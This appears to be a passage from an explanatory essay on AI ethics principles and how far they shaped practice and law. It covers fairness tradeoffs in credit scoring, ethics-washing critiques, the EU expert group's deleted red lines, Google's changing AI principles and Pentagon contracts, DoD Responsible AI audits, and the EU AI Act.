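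Real predictions contain mistakes, which create a further conflict. Suppose a third system approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It lends to 56 people in group A, of whom 8 default, and to 38 in group B, of whom 14 default. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but 14% of borrowers in group A default, compared with 37% in group B. Anyone who thinks approved borrowers should be equally likely to default in both groups would call this unfair.

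Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it stops the system from approving people who would not repay. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the system approves, and *f* the share of the others whom it approves. The share of approved borrowers who repay is then *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *p*, this share also differs between them, unless *f* is zero.

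All three developers can say that they follow a principle of fairness. The principle would forbid a bank from refusing everyone in group B, but it gives no basis for choosing between these systems. Mittelstadt accepted that such vagueness can help people adapt a principle to its context, but he worried that it can also hide a serious disagreement until someone has to build a system.

Laws can be ambiguous too. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky, who describe the ambiguity of fairness as well known, cite official texts on AI that include the EU's AI Act and an Idaho statute on risk assessment. They say that none of the existing texts resolves the realistic hypothetical case they pose. But a court or regulator can eventually settle how to interpret a law, whereas each company interprets a voluntary principle for itself.

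### Mittelstadt's proposals and the limits of the analogy

Mittelstadt made five proposals for what should come after the principles:

- Issuers should explain how their principles will have an effect, and support them with binding accountability, documentation and independent audits.
- Researchers should study AI systems in commercial use and build up precedents from real cases.
- Governments should consider licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police.
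- AI ethics should cover the conduct and business models of organisations as well as the behaviour of individual professionals.
- Developers should treat ethics as a continuing process and expect disagreements that no technical fix can settle.

The second proposal depends on companies giving outsiders access to their work. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019) reports that Mittelstadt wanted companies to disclose more about how they develop and audit their systems, and to include more ethicists and social scientists in their teams.

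The case for licensing is that societies license doctors and other professionals, but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. Licensing fits a little awkwardly with the proposal on organisations, because it holds individuals responsible for decisions their employers may have made. But an engineer who could lose a licence would have a good reason to refuse an unethical order, and the employer would find it harder to replace them with someone more obedient.

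Mittelstadt conceded that principlism in medicine "has not been an unqualified success" and that professional standards have not prevented all negligence. Doctors already had a long professional history and formal codes, yet the Tuskegee study continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code. The US Congress then passed a law on research in 1974, four years before the Belmont Report set out its principles. This history suggests that legal accountability is the most important of Mittelstadt's four features.

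Drug companies also have shareholders. Mittelstadt answered this objection by arguing that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. If so, regulation could presumably restrain AI companies too, without first turning AI development into a profession like medicine. Mittelstadt came close to accepting this when he wrote that the principled approach could be called successful if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes.

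*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) points out that most empirical research has looked at commercial technology companies, where the profit motive is a plausible explanation for broken commitments. It considers why responsible practice also varies among people strongly committed to a social purpose. If they too apply the same values very differently, a shared aim is not enough to make practice consistent. The paper also criticises the idea of a "gap" between principles and practice, because people partly work out what responsibility means while doing the work.

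### Ethics in place of law

Mittelstadt's four points would apply even if every issuer were sincere, which other critics doubted. They accused organisations of ethics washing, which means publishing ethical commitments to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the new industry self-regulation, an easy option for policy makers who were unable or unwilling to regulate. Wagner recalled a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

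Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base its ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission, if it cared about those rights, did not simply call for their implementation. People cannot go to court over a voluntary guideline that mentions a right, as they can over the right itself. Wagner called the result "potential fundamental rights", which the Commission would probably make binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly.

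To separate serious frameworks from the rest, Wagner proposed six minimum criteria:

- early and regular participation by outsiders
- independent external oversight
- openness about why decisions were taken
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for human rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law

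The EU guidelines came out after Wagner's essay and meet some of these criteria. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group, described the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). After the public consultation, a small legal task force separated legal duties from ethical ones, and the group restated that the guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. But no external body oversees the organisations that use them.

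Smuha answered the charge of ethics washing by arguing that AI needs both law and ethics. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and the Commission had never promised to stop making new ones. In June 2019 the same experts recommended that the Commission consider requiring traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives. Smuha's argument is a good defence of the Commission, which can propose laws, but not of a company that publishes principles and lobbies against regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, notes that AI developers have since introduced programmes with evaluations, incident reporting and risk management. It also cites scholars who warn that companies can use ethics statements as a substitute for real accountability.

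In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) examined what seven statements published up to May 2018 take for granted, including those of OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and the Montreal Declaration. The statements present AI as inevitable, leave its ethical problems to experts, and attribute those problems to poor design. They give business decisions much less scrutiny than design decisions. None of the seven offers "not building" as a real alternative. The closest is the Toronto Declaration, by human rights groups, under which companies "should consider" not deploying a system when the risk of discrimination is too high. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board without giving it a veto.

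Microsoft treated its facial recognition systems' poor performance on darker skin as a lack of inclusion and improved their accuracy. But to someone who objects to the surveillance itself, a more accurate system is worse. The technologist Nabil Hassein asked whose interests it would serve if machines could reliably identify Black people.

Greene and colleagues studied only seven statements and had no access to the discussions behind them, so their suggestion that the issuers excluded critical researchers is speculation, as they acknowledge. The EU guidelines also go further than any of the seven statements, saying that a system "should not proceed in that form" if developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off.

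Some critics wanted a different kind of ethics. Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* describes a proposal by media scholar Luke Munn to examine the existing systems of oppression in which people use AI, along with narrower work on accuracy and auditing. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Van Maanen (2022) partly blamed conventional ethics for focusing on principles, dilemmas and theory.

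### The red lines in the EU guidelines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the EU's expert group, accused the EU of ethics washing. He told Klöver and Fanta (2019), in *No red lines*, that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando had the job of defining red lines, things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and came up with several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final text contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable".

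Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies and three more from lobbying associations, while only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that the head of the lobbying group Digitaleurope had made sure the term disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

Smuha's account of the process is more favourable. The group adopted its text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could write a dissenting opinion, but none did, and all of them signed. Smuha added that the divisions on the most controversial points, such as artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, often did not follow the members' backgrounds. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports this for long-term risks. They wrote that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave if a section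 on those risks stayed in, and the group reduced it to a footnote.

None of this really answers Metzinger's criticism over the red lines. A consensus rule stops industry from imposing its views, but it also lets industry block a prohibition that others want. The group could vote if it failed to reach consensus, but half of its members came from companies and their associations. Smuha's examples of mixed divisions also do not include the red lines. The group kept most of the subject matter but replaced bans on certain uses with advice to consider them carefully. The guidelines list covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as "critical concerns", and they describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute.

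In the op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject. He dismissed the phrase "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. The guidelines applied the phrase to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the machine, which was meant to address this objection. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, so his assessment is not independent.

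The argument then moved to legislation. Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* urged the Commission to set red lines, and Molavi (2019) replied to Smuha that enforcing the law had to be the next step. The AI Act of 2024 banned some kinds of social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by police in public places, but it exempted military systems. Metzinger had always wanted binding rules, but he also continued to support ethical standards. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), he called the basic European idea absolutely right.

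### The case for keeping principles

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, objected that critics of ethics washing had begun to dismiss ethics altogether, treating it as a communications strategy, an alternative to political action, or ivory-tower theorising. Bietti saw moral philosophy as a way to evaluate competing policies, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. This seems right, since the charge of ethics washing is itself a moral judgement. But the argument supports moral reasoning much more than it supports a company's list of values.

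Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, defended the lists but accepted that principles are very difficult to turn into practice, even though people often describe them as a starting point for more specific rules. Seger saw more promise in their effect on professional culture, because principles can help a community maintain values and norms that make its members more willing to follow explicit rules. Seger therefore wanted principles to supplement external regulation. This partly answers Mittelstadt's point about history, because a young field has to start building its norms somewhere, but Seger's approach depends on the regulation existing.

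*Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Stix, 2021) focused on governments and made three proposals. Drafters should begin with a "landscape assessment" of the technology, the existing law and public understanding. They should involve a wide range of people and consult outsiders before, during and after drafting. Finally, they should provide tools for implementation, such as testing protocols and audit trails. Stix cited a New York City task force on automated decisions. Critics blamed its weak recommendations partly on a lack of resources to study the systems in use.

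These steps would help with missing information and unrepresentative committees, but they would not settle which meaning of fairness a bank should use. Consultation might reveal that disagreement earlier, though Stix accepted that consensus may be impossible on many topics. Stix's main evidence that principles can lead to law is the EU guidelines, whose seven requirements were the basis for the obligations on high-risk systems in the Commission's 2020 proposals. Stix disclosed having worked as the expert group's coordinator, as Smuha also had. Two ethicists in the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

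A more radical alternative is to go beyond principlism. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI agents for software engineers, argues that principles can conflict without showing which should come first, and that relying on them neglects traditions such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. A utilitarian bank could at least choose between the three lending systems by estimating their effects on everyone's welfare. But its engineers would first have to agree on utilitarianism, and principlism became popular partly because people who disagree about moral theory can still use it.

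Stix also warned that it might be too early to judge the documents, since governments are slow and most of the principles were then about two years old. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* still reported in 2025 that there was little evidence that the documents had improved the design of AI systems, but for this it cited Mittelstadt's 2019 paper, published only months after the EU and OECD texts.

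## What the principles changed in practice

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave the ACM's code of ethics to some developers, withheld it from others, and compared the two groups' decisions. They found no effect. The code covers computing in general and mentions machine learning only briefly, so the result applies to AI principles only by analogy.

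### Experiments on codes of ethics

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Participants then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, or answered that they were unsure. Seven situations came from questions programmers had posted online about subjects such as collecting user data, and four came from an earlier study of business students.

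Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for either students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at work. Among professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code chose to stay, as did 84% of those who had not.

This is good evidence that showing people a code has no large effect on what they say they would do, but it does not rule out a moderate one. In another situation, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50% of those without it. Even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 11 tests. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general statement about ethics. The company was also fictional,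 so participants could not lose their jobs for ignoring the code.

McNamara and colleagues found one difference in students' decisions that their experiment had not caused. Nineteen students recognised a situation based on Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to build it. Students may learn more from a vivid example than from a rule, but those who follow the news may also differ from their classmates in other ways.

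A 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues pooled over 30 years of research on unethical decisions in organisations. Having a code of conduct had no detectable effect, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that this conclusion rests on a limited number of studies, and argues that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. Much of the research also compares existing organisations without changing anything in them, so a well-run firm might both enforce its code and have little misconduct without one causing the other.

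Neither study tested AI principles directly. If the results carry over, publishing most of the documents from 2016 to 2020 would have changed little by itself, because hardly any came with enforcement. The same conclusion follows from Mittelstadt's argument about accountability. But principles could still matter in other ways. For example, employees could hold their employer to them, or legislators could copy their text.

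### Google's principles from 2018 to 2026

Google's principles followed a staff protest. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned in May. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and published its principles a few days later, on 7 June.

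Google's *AI Principles* set out seven aims. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. Most of this could have come from any list of the period. The less common part was a section on four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google could accept a material risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it
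- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google's pledge to rule out some uses of AI, including weapons, had no real equivalent in the seven earlier statements that Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Diane Greene (2018) told customers that the company would forgo certain types of government contract because of its principles. But CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to its word. Google would also continue non-combat military work such as search and rescue.

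The petition and the resignations most likely caused both Google's withdrawal from Maven and its principles. The exclusions in the principles cannot explain the withdrawal, because Google had already decided to leave. The project continued without Google and still finds objects in images and video for US military commands.

Better evidence of an effect comes from October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. One of its stated reasons was that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may not have been able to win the contract anyway.

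In 2021, with the exclusions still in place, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the companies agreed not to deny their services to particular government entities. Such a term leaves a supplier few ways to enforce rules about what its customers do. Google has said the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

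On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section of its AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The three themes of the revised principles are bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress (Google, 2025). Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the new commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", which is meant to align Google's work with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights. An outsider could have checked a contract against the old list, but under the new wording Google decides what oversight is appropriate.

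James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had developed rapidly since 2018, from a niche research topic into a technology that people use everywhere. They also said that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on aims that include national security. This is a reason to work with the armed forces of democracies, but it does not seem to require dropping the exclusion of surveillance that violates international norms.

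*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies covered by agreements on AI for classified networks. The BBC described Google's terms in October, and *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (Wang, 2026) summarises its report in Chinese. The Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. That condition appears to allow autonomous weapons if the oversight is "appropriate", whereas the 2018 list excluded weapons.

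Around 600 employees reportedly opposed the agreement, and several left (Kanchwala, 2026, *"I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience"*). A director left in June (Collins, 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*). Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts a failed internal campaign against the deal and reports that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the same month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stressed that she objected to existing military contracts, not to a speculative AI apocalypse.

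According to Wang, Google defends itself by saying that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely. Liguori said that people at the company feared retaliation. She spoke to the BBC even though her contract in principle barred her from ever criticising Google, and Breese credits her with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff.

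Richardson and King (2026) wrote in February, in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, that Google was applying its AI principles to its products and research. Google may well be doing so, because the current version doesn't prohibit any particular kind of application, which makes it easier to follow.

Employees protested in 2018 and again in 2026, but Google gave up the contract only the first time. One company's history is not enough to establish why. By 2026 fewer employees seem to have objected, the Pentagon wanted much more AI, and Google's rivals had signed similar agreements. The principles did not prevent the change, and Google rewrote them before it signed. But a company has little reason to delete a promise that doesn't restrict it, so the exclusions Google removed had probably been at least an inconvenience.

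### The Pentagon's own principles

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under these principles, its AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), describes how the Department of Defense tried to apply its principles. A May 2021 memorandum reaffirmed them and set six "Responsible AI" tenets for carrying them out. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort. One product was the *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023) quotes the department calling the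 toolkit "a voluntary process".

GAO, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the department in mid-2025 about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that all ten had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the tenets. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use.

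The central office was also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts filled by February 2026. In April its records showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that during this gap officials in four parts of the department had problems that collaboration would have helped with. A Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, the kind of environment for which the Pentagon later signed up Google.

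GAO warned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its survey had no comparison group, so it shows how far the Pentagon had carried out its plan, but not what the Pentagon would have built without one. The plan probably led to the oversight bodies, because the governance tenet calls for them. GAO's figures cannot show whether these bodies made any system safer.

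The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But GAO reports that under a strategy issued in January 2026, Responsible AI is to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon still used the name Responsible AI, but it now wanted models without companies' own ethical limits, such as a supplier's list of excluded applications.

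### From principles to law

The principles' influence is easier to trace in legislation because drafters often name their sources. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's ethics guidelines. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The final Act of 2024 also cites the guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

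The seven requirements in the guidelines did not all become equally strong duties:

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main counterpart for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee the system and stop it (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality (Article 10), with privacy mostly left to existing law |
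| Transparency | Automatic logs and clear instructions for use (Articles 12 and 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes only (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Technical documentation, quality management and fines (Articles 11, 17 and 99) |

The requirements to test for robustness and keep logs, which engineers can carry out, became full articles. Fairness was reduced mainly to examining data, and societal well-being has no binding counterpart. Hagendorff had noticed the same preference for problems with technical solutions in the guidelines themselves.

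The closest match between the experts' 2019 guidelines and the EU AI Act is the stop button. The experts could only ask organisations whether they had one, but Article 14 of the Act obliges providers to let a person interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The experts also worried that people would rely too much on a system, and Article 14 requires providers to enable those who oversee it to remain aware of that tendency.

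Parts of the Act already apply. The bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The requirements in the table, which are the part of the Act that owes most to the guidelines, were due to apply to most high-risk systems from the same month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, because the supporting technical standards were late.

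The documents show that the guidelines shaped what the law requires, but not that the EU would have left AI unregulated without them. Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on AI in July 2019, while campaigning to lead the Commission, and many groups were asking for it. The origin of the bans is less clear. Scoring of citizens was one of the red lines that Metzinger wanted in the guidelines, and the expert group called for a ban on mass scoring in its policy recommendations of June 2019. But others also objected to the practice, so the similar ban in the law is not enough to show whose objection the legislators adopted.

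The OECD's main contribution to the Act is the definition of an AI system. The OECD's November 2023 definition and the one in Article 3 of the Act are nearly identical, and both say that such a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to the recitals, the EU wanted to align its definition closely with the work of international organisations, though they do not name the OECD. The EU may also have influenced the OECD, which added "content" to its list of AI outputs only in 2023, after the Commission had included it in its 2021 draft.

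The OECD's influence is more explicit in the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its explanatory report states that the drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 text. But a definition only determines which systems a law covers, not what their makers have to do. The OECD's five principles may also have influenced those duties, but similar wording about transparency or safety is weak evidence of this because so many documents contain it.

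Governments revised the OECD text in May 2024 without adding penalties. By then it had 47 adherents, including the European Union, up from 42 at its adoption.

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation sets out four values and ten principles, most of which had appeared in earlier lists, and gives guidance for eleven policy areas, including education, health and the environment. UNESCO also offers governments a method for assessing how ready their laws and institutions are for AI.

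The recommendation is firmer than the EU guidelines on some points. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, where the EU expert group used softer language about "critical concerns". But it is not legally binding, and states only have to report on what they have done. China, which has one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, was among the countries that adopted it.
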